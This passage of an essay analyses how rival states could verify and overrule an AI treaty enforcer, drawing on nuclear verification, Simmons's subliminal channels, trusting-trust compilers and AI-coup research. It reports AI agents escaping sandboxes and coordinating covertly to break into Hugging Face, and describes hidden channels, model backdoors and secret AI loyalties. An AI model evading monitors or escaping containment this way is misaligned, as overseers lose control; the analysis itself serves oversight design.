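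These results count against a panel whose members each check one part of the enforcer's work. The remedy that worked also has a weakness. A lead that can change everything is again a single last guardian, and if A corrupts it, the whole team is corrupted. A and B might do better to have several systems each examine the whole case alone, as the single agents did, and compare verdicts only at the end. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement, and all their models were versions of Claude.

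### Isolation that did not hold

Keeping guardians apart is harder than it sounds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents had been running in separate sandboxes, which are closed-off environments meant to contain a program, but they communicated on a message board that nobody had approved and coordinated their work over several days.

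An overseer's diagram can show far more separate systems than there are independent ones. A group of 1,200 guardians could in theory tolerate 399 that lie. But if the guardians run on similar models and can communicate, an argument that persuades one may persuade hundreds. Testing has the same problem, because a thousand clean results are strong evidence if they come from separate trials but much weaker evidence if the systems under test can share information.

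At least one agent behaved as an independent guardian should. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* quotes an agent that called another agent's activity malicious and declined to take part, but its refusal did not stop the others.

The investigation depended on the company under investigation. According to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They wrote that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A and B would need the right to examine their guardians' isolation without the supplier's permission.

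### How independent would rivals' machines be?

If A and B each built their own checking model, deliberate sabotage would be unlikely to affect both models in the same way, which is one valuable kind of independence. A has no reason to plant a backdoor that helps B, and neither state would give the other's engineers access to its model.

Honest mistakes, by contrast, could be shared, because developers in both states would probably train their models on much of the same public text and imagery, read the same research and perhaps buy chips and software from the same suppliers. One developer might even train its model on the other's outputs. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues compared models by country, so the evidence is indirect. But Goel and colleagues studied both Chinese and American models, and found that errors grew more alike across developers as models became more capable.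 Bad behaviour may be shared too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

Shared mistakes would also make cheating easier. A could test decoys on its own model until it found some that worked, and the more alike the two models were, the better those decoys would work on B's.

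The states could measure the overlap by showing both models the same staged violations. Suppose each model misses 100 out of 1,000 hidden launchers. If their errors are independent, about 10 launchers should escape both models. If both miss the same 40, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and A and B should base their estimates on the 40. Knight and Leveson made the same kind of comparison with their 27 programs.

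This works only for fairly common failures. If A and B each missed one launcher in 1,000 and their misses were independent, both would miss the same launcher about once in a million. To be 95 percent sure that the true rate was no higher, testers would have to stage about 3 million launchers without a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude for similar reasons that experiments can't justify assuming independence in software that has to be extremely reliable. The smaller test is practical, but it covers only the kinds of camouflage thought of by the testers, who may have the same blind spots as the designers.

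Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers look for ways components could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on luck for diversity. A and B could have one model read radar and another read photographs, so that cloud or a painted decoy would be less likely to fool both. They could also send people to inspect suspicious sites on the ground.

The extra checker could be quite poor and still be worth having. In the example with three checkers, 2.7 percent of abuses get past both of the first two, and a third model of the same kind reduces this only to about 2 percent. Human inspectors who missed 30 percent of abuses, but for reasons unrelated to the models' mistakes, would reduce it to 0.8 percent. They would be better than a third model as long as they missed less than 77 percent.

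## How rival states can each check a machine they share

Another advantage of human inspectors is that B can send its own. B trained them, pays them and already relies on people like them to guard its secrets. If they find that the enforcer counts A's launchers accurately, B doesn't have to take anyone else's word for it. A can send its own team to check how the enforcer counts B's launchers.

This offers a way out of the regress of knowledge, in which every checker needs another checker. It is enough for each state to be able to test the machine by means it already trusts. A's chain of checks then ends with A's own engineers, and B's with B's. The two states don't need a final checker whom both trust, and they would probably never find one.

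B's engineers might be careless or take bribes, but B already runs that risk when it lets them build its missiles. Their findings don't give B the power to stop the machine, so the regress of power remains.

States already verify nuclear treaties largely in this way. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with their arms treaties using their own satellites and, for some treaties, their own inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind. However, those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undetected violations would not appear in the record. Earlier, weaker systems did worse. One for the Non-Proliferation Treaty focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly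 missed secret ones.

### Sensors on a rival's soil

Separate checks are harder to arrange when one state's instrument must be on the other's territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, worked on this problem for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Suppose state B places seismic sensors in state A to detect underground explosions. B fears that A will replace the recording of an explosion with one from a quiet day. A fears that the sensors will also transmit other information, such as the movements of A's missiles. If the sensors encrypted everything, B would be satisfied, but A couldn't tell what they were sending.

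The solution developed in steps:

1. The two states seal the sensor in a steel tube and bury it under concrete. Anyone who digs it up shakes it, and it records the disturbance.
2. The sensor encrypts each reading with a secret key. B gives A a different key, which can decrypt messages but can't create them. A reads each message, confirms that it holds only the agreed data and passes it on. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. If A invents an encrypted message, B will find the 16 zeros in it only about once in 65,536 tries.
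3. B could still use its secret key to fabricate an explosion, and A could dismiss a real recording as a fabrication. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, which Simmons published in 1988, therefore links several authentication systems, one from each party. A forger would need the secrets of all of them.

After the third step, each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and a neutral state can add a part of its own. Nobody can fake a record undetected unless all of the parties collude. Sandia later recommended a related method, public-key authentication, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*.

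Simmons also found a flaw in the second step. Simmons (1998) writes in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Soviet sensors would send signed reports through an American station, which could read them but not forge them. But in some signature methods the signer picks a random number, so one message has many valid signatures. A sensor could try one number after another until part of the signature encoded the silo's position. Identifying one silo in 1,000 takes ten bits, so finding a suitable signature would take about 1,000 tries. The Americans would see only the agreed yes or no in the message, and would forward it with the position hidden in the signature.

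Two signature methods that Simmons examined could carry a hidden message the same length as the open one. A device's maker can hide information wherever the device has a free choice in what it sends, so one remedy is a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons himself said the missile plan was dropped because of its cost, not this flaw.

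### Devices that look at warheads

A treaty that limited warheads, and not just the missiles that carry them, would need a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy. Radiation measurements can do this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's design. Researchers have therefore built prototypes that take the measurement inside a closed box and show only whether the object passes. No treaty has used one. The inspector, B, fears that the warhead's owner, A, has rigged the box to pass dummies. A fears that the box will store the design, so A won't let B take the box home to examine once it has measured a real warhead.

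Random selection helps a state check a machine that its rival built. Suppose A builds ten copies, and B picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If A has rigged one copy, B has a 10 percent chance of using it and a 90 percent chance of dismantling it. If A has rigged more than one, B is certain to dismantle at least one of them. A's best chance of avoiding detection is therefore 10 percent, provided that B can recognise a rigged copy when it dismantles one.

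If the machine uses modern electronics, one state may not be able to tell whether the other has tampered with it. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. They did not add or move any parts, and even an electron microscope would have trouble finding the change.

In their 2019 paper *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser responded with a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The processor has about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to examine individually, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions. The 6502's designers had no reason to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and B can buy old copies for itself.

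A processor this simple can't do much. It can compare radiation readings, but it couldn't run a model that recognises launchers in satellite images. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, writes that three decades of work on jointly trusted electronics for nuclear inspections have produced nothing more complex than extremely minimal chips.

### An inspectorate that one member used for spying

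States can also rely on a shared inspectorate, but the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows how that can fail. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It borrowed much of its staff and equipment from governments. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover to spy on Iraq for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and the antennas intercepted Iraqi military communications.

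UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. Iraq had hidden weapons from them and obstructed their work. The spying did not end the inspections, but Iraq had long accused the inspectors of it, and the reports of spying made it harder to send them back. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. The new inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

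In Simmons's second step, A reads everything the monitor's equipment sends, which Iraq had no way to do. Other members of the Security Council also depended on the findings of a body whose equipment one member had used for its own purposes. Inspectors who are hired directly have fewer divided loyalties, but every state still has to trust the same people. If B had its own instruments and A could read their output, A could not compromise B's knowledge by corrupting a shared office.

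### Checking one compiler with another

Even if nobody has tampered with the device's wiring, B needs to know what its software does. Reading the source code, the version that programmers write, isn't enough. A program called a compiler translates source code into the instructions that a computer follows, and someone may have rigged the compiler to translate it wrongly.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated its own source code. Thompson could then delete them from the source code, and every new version of the compiler would inherit them from the old one. B could look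 for the trick with a program that inspects other programs, but a compiler made that program too. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely write themselves.

David Wheeler, a computer security researcher, set out a way to cut this regress short in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Suppose A supplies a compiler with its source code and says the compiler produced itself from that code.

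1. B translates the source code with a compiler of its own. The result won't look like A's compiler, because two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code says.
2. B uses this result to translate the same source code again.
3. B compares the second result with the compiler that A supplied. If A is honest, the two will match exactly.

If A's compiler contains Thompson's trick, the two compiled versions won't match unless B's compiler contains the same trick. B's compiler can be slow and have other faults, but the test requires that a compiler always produce the same output from the same code. A can test B's software the same way, using a compiler made in A. Neither state needs an incorruptible compiler, because a cheat would have to corrupt both sides' compilers.

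A match proves only that the program corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the code. Reading the code would reveal much less about an AI model. B could repeat the training and confirm that the declared data and program produce the declared weights. But people can't tell from the data and the program how the model will behave in every case, and a backdoor like those Goldwasser and colleagues describe could be hidden in the random numbers that training starts from.

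### Two designs for AI computing

Two current proposals for checking AI computing take opposite views of whether rivals can trust the same chip. Petrie and colleagues hope they can. In their design, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through a small processor in a sealed device. The plans would be public, so engineers in A and B could each audit them. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the device's secret keys, and states could have it destroy the AI chip too. This mechanism would be separate from the processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. All the states concerned would monitor the factories.

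Public plans let each state check the design at home. But B also has to know that the devices in A's data centres match the plans, which is Thompson's problem again, now in hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique for verifying chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update can't repair a sabotaged chip either. Scher and Thiergart call jointly trusted computing "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), although they think engineers could design and test one version of the sealed device in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

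Cankaya starts from the assumption that no such chip will exist. Under this scheme, B would check A's data centre as follows:

1. All traffic in and out passes through cables fitted with B's devices. These compute fingerprints of the traffic and send B only the fingerprints.
2. A glass splitter in the outgoing cable gives A a copy of everything B's devices send. A computes the same fingerprints, so it would notice any extra message.
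3. A stores the traffic. Later, B picks fingerprints at random and demands the data behind them.
4. A takes that data into a sealed room in its own data centre. There, a computer from A and a computer from B each confirm the fingerprints, repeat the computation and check it against the treaty.
5. A result leaves the room only if the two computers agree.

Each state relies on its own computers. The splitters are among the few parts that both must trust, and they have no electronics. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. Both states must also rely on guards and inspections to make sure no cable bypasses the devices.

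Much of the remaining design is meant to close hidden channels of the kind Simmons found. B's devices could hide a message in the timing of their light signals, so A's equipment receives the signals and resends them at times of its own. A second splitter lets B confirm that A changed nothing else. Some network traffic needs unpredictable numbers, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them, so A and B each commit to a number before either reveals one, then combine the two. A small leak remains because B's computer can disagree on purpose. Each false alarm leaks one bit to B, so the states must agree in advance on how many false alarms they will tolerate.

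B's trusted computer may be too simple to repeat a large AI computation. It can give the work to a fast chip that B doesn't trust, as long as it withholds the answer A claimed. The chip then can't copy A's answer, so it has to do the computation to get the right one.

| | Sealed device on each chip | Each side's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| What both states must trust | The device, its enclosure and its factory | Glass fibres, guards and inspections |
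| Works with existing chips | Only with modification | Yes |
| Can block a forbidden computation | Yes | No, it can only reveal one |
| Main unsolved problem | Proving that nobody sabotaged the device | Telling a fault from a violation |

Both remain proposals. Cankaya calls the scheme a working draft, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration of the device on the cables. The scheme is better suited to letting A and B each find out what the other is doing, because it requires much less shared trust. An enforcer that had to stop a computation would need something more, such as the sealed device.

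### What three hundred checks can show

Repeating all of A's computing would require a second data centre as large as the first, so B checks a random sample. If a fraction *v* of A's records break the rules, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *v*, and *n* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. For *v* = 1 percent and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. So if 300 checks find nothing, B can say with 95 percent confidence that violations make up less than about 1 percent of the records. This limit is about 3/*n*, almost regardless of the data centre's size, so 10,000 clean checks lower it to 0.03 percent.

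Small-scale cheating also becomes risky if it continues. If A breaks the rules in 0.1 percent of its records and B makes 300 checks a day, B has a 26 percent chance of catching A on the first day and a 99.99 percent chance within a month. Cankaya argues that this favours the verifier, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to escape detection every time.

Like the inspectorate's sample of cleared images, these checks would probably miss a single breach, so they work best for violations that require a lot of computing, such as training a forbidden model. B also has to recognise the violations it examines. If it recognises only half of them, it needs about 600 checks to reach the same limit, and if A has found a disguise that always works, no number of checks is enough. Sampling also reveals nothing about a data centre that A has kept secret, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues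 leave to others.

False alarms cause more trouble. A check may fail because of a software error or a stray cosmic ray, and Cankaya admits that a failed check doesn't show its cause. One reader of Cankaya's draft replied that a state could exploit this by cheating rarely enough for its violations to pass for faults. Suppose 1 check in 1,000 fails even when A is honest, and B makes 10,000 checks a day. B then sees about 10 failures a day. If A cheats in 0.03 percent of its records, B sees about 13, well within normal variation. But over 100 days, B would expect about 1,000 failures and see about 1,300, far more than chance would explain.

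B can draw that conclusion only if it knows how often honest checks fail, and A has a reason to make its equipment look unreliable during the trial period. B could protect itself by measuring the failure rate on its own copies of the equipment. This is more than a political question, because the failure rate limits what any later investigation can prove.

### What monitoring gives away

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that a better monitor can make an agreement harder to reach. He begins with the test-ban talks of 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors who came to find out might also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban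 underground tests.

Daley thinks the same conflict will be worse for AI, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless data. A series of reports that say only that A has complied may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, the reports may reveal much more, and a rival can store the data until it has better tools to analyse it. A therefore restricts what it shares, which leaves B less certain that A is complying. Politicians in B who oppose the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter monitoring, and A becomes more worried about spying.

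B would get 0.42 from its bargain with A and 0.32 from war, so it could accept a risk of up to about 24 percent that the enforcer was rigged. If monitoring also exposes secrets worth 0.05 to B, that limit falls to about 12 percent. If the secrets are worth more than 0.10, B should refuse even an enforcer it knows is not rigged.

Daley would require "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can separate proof of compliance from everything else and check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's scheme comes close, since A sees every signal sent to B. But Daley considers it unproven that any system can achieve this against a hostile state, and no treaty can control what B's spies infer from other sources. Joint tests beforehand might at least show how much a system detects and how much it leaks. Scientists from many countries spent two decades on such tests before the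 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Daley warns that states will not have that long with AI.

The loop doesn't have to end in failure. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They had inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, so each side could learn the drawbacks of inspections while less was at risk.

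### From measuring to judging

Two computers that work correctly will always compute the same fingerprint from the same file, so if A's and B's fingerprints differ, one of the computers is faulty or one of the states is cheating. But if A and B each use their own model to judge whether objects are launchers or decoys, the models will sometimes disagree even if nobody cheats. A state that wanted to block a verdict could therefore rig its model to disagree and pass this off as an honest difference. If a verdict counted only when both models agreed, as in Cankaya's sealed room, that state could block any verdict it wanted.

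The states could instead share one judging model, and some of the methods above would still work. Each state could confirm on its own computers that the agreed model had received the agreed evidence and produced the announced verdict. Different chips round numbers differently, which can change a model's output, but Cankaya cites a system, Verde, that gets identical results from several kinds of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the arithmetic. A could then neither replace the model nor alter its verdict.

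Each state could also test the judge in the sealed room with cases the other had never seen. B would then not have to rely on A's tests, but passing both sets would not show that the judge was fair, because a model with a well-made backdoor would also pass, and A's and B's testers might overlook the same kinds of error. Scher and Thiergart think a jointly trusted AI evaluator could verify complex claims without exposing secrets, but only if AI develops favourably.

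Longer verdicts bring back the hidden channel. A ruling of "breach" or "clear" carries only one bit, but a written opinion involves thousands of word choices, and the model's builder could have trained it to hide a message in them. Yet a state facing punishment will want to see the reasons. The states could keep the full opinion in the sealed room for people from both sides to read, and release only the ruling.

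A and B would do best to replace as much judgement as they can with measurement. The treaty could define a launcher by its length, heat and surrounding tracks, which each state could measure for itself. Some objects would still fit the definition badly. People would have to decide those cases, and their decision would take effect only if they could make the machine accept it.

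## Whether states and publics can still overrule the enforcer

The philosopher David Hume thought that people can make any ruler accept their decisions if enough of them want to. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that the many are stronger than the few who govern them, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". People obey because they believe that the government benefits them or has a right to rule. Even a tyrant needs this kind of support from some people. A Roman emperor might rule his ordinary subjects by force, but he had to persuade the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who used that force for him. The guard killed the emperor Pertinax in 193 and then auctioned his throne.

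If Hume is right, the regress of power ends with the governed, who can stop any ruler by refusing to obey. In his lecture, Hurwicz gives a version of this argument in which voters remove corrupt officials peacefully. The next official then has a selfish reason to stay honest, so an aroused public can replace an endless chain of guardians. Hurwicz assumes that people can vote freely, but the officials they might dismiss often run the election.

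Hume also argues that a tyrant can't rule by fear alone, because one man's strength doesn't reach far. People fear the tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders, so they may all go on obeying a ruler whom nearly everyone wants to remove.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a problem of coordination among citizens. A simple version has one ruler and two citizens. Here the ruler can stand for a machine enforcer and the citizens for states A and B. In this example, which uses invented figures, each state gets 8 a year while the enforcer is honest. A state loses 3 if the enforcer abuses it and 1 if it challenges the enforcer. A challenge succeeds only if both states join it. The table shows what each state gets in a year when the enforcer abuses only B.

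| | B challenges | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 7, B gets 5 |
| A gives way | A gets 8, B gets 4 | A gets 8, B gets 5 |

A does better by giving way, whatever B does. B can foresee this, so it gives way too and keeps 5 instead of 4. The enforcer can therefore abuse one state at a time without resistance.

A may decide differently if it looks further ahead. If it abandons B now, B will have no reason to help A later, and the enforcer can take 3 from each of them every year. If A helps B, it loses 1 this year but avoids losing 3 in every later year. Helping is worthwhile if A values each year more than a quarter as much as the year before.

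Even a far-sighted A will help only if it agrees that the enforcer has done something wrong. Suppose the enforcer cuts off B's computing power because it has counted a 101st launcher, and B replies that the object is a decoy. If A believes the enforcer, it will stay out. B gains 2 from a joint challenge and loses 1 from a failed one, so it should challenge only if it thinks the chance of A joining is above one in three.

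Weingast concludes that limits on a ruler last when citizens agree on what the limits are and will act together against a ruler who breaks them, because the ruler then has an interest in respecting them. One of his cases is England's Glorious Revolution. The Tories had supported the Crown while it attacked their rivals, the Whigs. When James II turned on the Tories as well, leaders of both parties backed William of Orange against him in 1688. The following year, Parliament listed things that no king could do, so the two parties would not have to work out each time whether the king had gone too far.

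A treaty could contain a similar list for a machine enforcer, but it would have to be clear enough for rivals to read it the same way. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people who punish wrongdoing without a central authority need a shared scheme that defines what deserves punishment, and an institution that can state what the scheme contains. They admit they can't yet explain how to build such an order where none exists.

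In Weingast's model, everyone can see what the ruler has done. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, considers citizens who see only how the ruler has treated them personally, and who notice a protest only if it is large enough. The ruler can then cheat one citizen without alarming the rest, and Fearon proves that the citizens get nothing in any equilibrium without protests.

Elections can solve this problem because everyone notices when a ruler cancels one and so knows when to rebel. The results also combine what each voter knows about the ruler's conduct. States could copy this by having the enforcer's mandate lapse on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it. If the machine still imposed penalties after its mandate lapsed, every state would know, without inspecting its code, that it had broken the rules.

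The vote still has to be backed by a threat of rebellion. In Fearon's model, a ruler can always take everything once and then fall from power. If the ruler collects 100 a year and values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, the citizens have to let it keep at least 10 a year, or it will gain more by taking the whole 100 and losing power. This arrangement would not restrain a ruler that nobody could remove, because it depends on the ruler falling after it takes everything.

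### When machines supply the force

Madison put numbers on Hume's argument in *The Federalist 46* (1788), where he answered fears that the new federal government would use its army against the states. He estimated that a country could keep at most one in 25 of the men able to bear arms in a standing army. For the United States, that meant 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers, and the states could oppose them with a militia of nearly half a million, at least 16 times as many. But this ratio assumes that soldiers are drawn from the population, and a government with enough factories could build a robot army larger than any militia.

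Governments also depend on the people who carry out their orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Dragu and Polborn argue that when officials are ordered to violate people's rights, they decide whether to obey partly by guessing what other officials will do. If human rights laws are widely known, each official has more reason to expect the others to refuse.

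Even an autocrat may benefit from depending on others in this way. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that potential supporters know a leader will be tempted to cheat them after winning power. The leader can therefore recruit many of them only by giving them the means to judge and bring down a leader who cheats. This gives leaders a selfish reason to accept limits on their power. A leader with an army of loyal machines would lack that reason, having no supporters to reassure.

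Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power. Today a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. If AI could do both jobs, one person or a small group could replace these people with systems that obeyed nobody else. The plotters could also give AI systems a secret loyalty that would persist when other people used them, or keep the best planning and hacking systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

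A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* points out that whoever seizes power with machines has to trust those machines, and can't easily use people to control them. The plotter would be in the position of Hume's emperor, with an AI system as the Praetorian Guard. That risk might discourage a careful plotter, but it would not help the public, who could lose power to the machine instead.

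Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most capable ones, and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers for a machine enforcer would make it harder for one company's engineers to take it over. Audits would help less, because a backdoor can be well hidden.

The danger to A and B exists even if the enforcer has no weapons. If A's generals rely on AI to run A's army, a small group could take over A without the soldiers' help and then use A's vote to change the treaty. B would then be dealing with a government that A's citizens could no longer restrain.

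### Could anyone overthrow a dominant machine?

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution served by loyal AI could keep its power for as long as it liked, apart from a possible meeting with an alien civilisation. The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The institution already has military and economic dominance that nobody can contest.
2. It can make any number of AI systems that will stay loyal to its goals.
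3. Those systems will try to survive and keep the power to coerce for as long as possible.

Loyal AI could do all the work the institution needs, from commanding its forces to generating its electricity. People could no longer threaten it by going on strike or refusing to fight, so they would have to attack it. But there would be far more loyal machines than people, and the machines could watch for plots.

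The argument includes a rough estimate of the cost of watching everyone. In 2022, renting eight AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they might do as much computing as a human brain. At that price, giving each of 8 billion people a full-time machine watcher would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 6-fold fall would bring the cost to about $117 trillion a year, and a 300-fold fall would bring it to $2.3 trillion, less than governments now spend on their armed forces.

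The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests it might only have to stop people from building powerful weapons and escaping into space to found a rival civilisation. It might also have to suppress some ideas or technologies, for example if its own AI was less capable than AI that others could build. The main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since a hack could do more damage in a world that relied on one central system.

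*AGI and Lock-in* adds that an institution could be safe from revolution and still let the population change it by voting. In Fearon's model, rulers respect elections because they fear rebellion. The dominant institution would not face that threat, so it would respect a vote only if its goals required it to. People could overrule it only if its makers had given it the right goals and it had kept them, so they would again be relying on a final guardian to be trustworthy without oversight.

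The second assumption goes far beyond what current AI developers can achieve. Designers could try to avoid the third by building an enforcer that doesn't resist being switched off. States have the most direct control over the first. As long as A and B keep their own weapons, the enforcer doesn't have uncontested dominance. A settlement like the one in *Freeing Thucydides*, in which states permanently give up hard power, would deliberately create that dominance.

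### A switch that stops good and bad enforcers alike

A and B could keep a switch that turns the enforcer off, but a check strong enough to stop a bad enforcer can also stop a good one. The bargain in the first example gives A 0.58 of the territory and B 0.42. Once A has grown strong, war would be worth 0.72 to A. If A can switch off the machine by itself, it can then demand at least 0.72, so it gains 0.14 or more by using the switch on a good enforcer. B needs a switch to protect itself, because a machine that A had rigged would leave B with nothing.

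| Who can switch the machine off | The machine is honest and A has grown strong | A has rigged the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Either state alone | A switches it off and takes at least 0.72 | B switches it off |
| Only A and B together | It stays on and B keeps 0.42 | It stays on and B gets nothing |
| Any two of A, B and a third state, C | It stays on unless C sides with A | It stays on unless C sides with B |

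If either state can act alone, the commitment problem returns, and B again has a reason to attack before A grows stronger. If they must act together, B has no protection from a rigged machine. The third rule is better than the other two, but it gives C great power over both states. A could offer C a share of what it would gain. C would also have to find out whether the machine was rigged before it could vote wisely.

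Federations have the same problem. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) argue in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* that a central government that is too strong can overpower its members, while under one that is too weak the members shirk their duties until the federation falls apart. Measures against either danger make the other worse. The United States began with a weak central government. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay, and often they didn't. The constitution that Madison defended gave the federal government the power to tax, and people worried instead that it would overpower the states.

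### The atomic plans of 1946

Governments argued over this dilemma in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal led its five consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March, rejected a ban on bombs policed only by inspectors, because countries would still run their own uranium mines and plants, and each would suspect the others of preparing to make weapons. It proposed that an international authority control the mines and run the dangerous plants itself.

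The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. Any country could seize the ones on its own soil, but the seizure would warn everyone else, and other countries would have similar plants. The country that seized them would therefore gain no monopoly and perhaps no lead. The report set no punishment for a seizure, relying instead on countries having little to gain from breaking the agreement.

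President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought an agreement without penalties would be worthless. On June 14 he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that any country that broke the agreement must face swift and certain punishment, and that no country should be able to use a veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

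The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Most UN members were friendly to the United States, so Moscow expected an authority without a veto to serve American interests and interfere in the Soviet economy. In December the commission endorsed the main points of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin was already building it during the talks and might have refused any plan.

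Baruch had a point, because a promise that nobody enforces doesn't solve the commitment problem. But the UN could punish a great power only through a war fought by its other members, and removing the veto would not have changed that. Acheson had objected to Baruch's penalties for much the same reason. A machine enforcer with its own weapons would supply the force that Baruch's plan lacked. It would also strengthen the Soviet objection, because in 1946 Moscow could at least have relied on its army to defy a hostile UN majority.

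The Acheson–Lilienthal approach requires states to accept less. A and B could apply it by spreading the enforcer's data centres among five countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would get only a fifth of the computing power. This would weaken enforcement, because every host would have the equipment to run powerful AI of its own, just as every country with an atomic plant would have had a head start in making bombs if the agreement collapsed. Spreading the data centres also protects less well against a faulty machine than against seizure by a state, because five copies of one AI model might all turn against their hosts at once, which atomic plants in five countries would not have done.

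### Ways of keeping the power to overrule

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, describes a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will seek during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Read literally, Burnham's principle would rule out an enforcer that nobody could switch off. It would not settle which humans should be in control, since an enforcer that obeyed only A's generals would satisfy the principle without making B any safer.

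Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that each state should keep control. He thought that states should rationally form a world republic with enforceable laws, but that they would not accept one. He also feared that a world state would become a despotism, which he expected to collapse eventually into anarchy. He proposed a federation of free states that would exist only to keep the peace and could not compel its members. A machine that served such a federation could count launchers and publish the totals, but it couldn't punish anyone.

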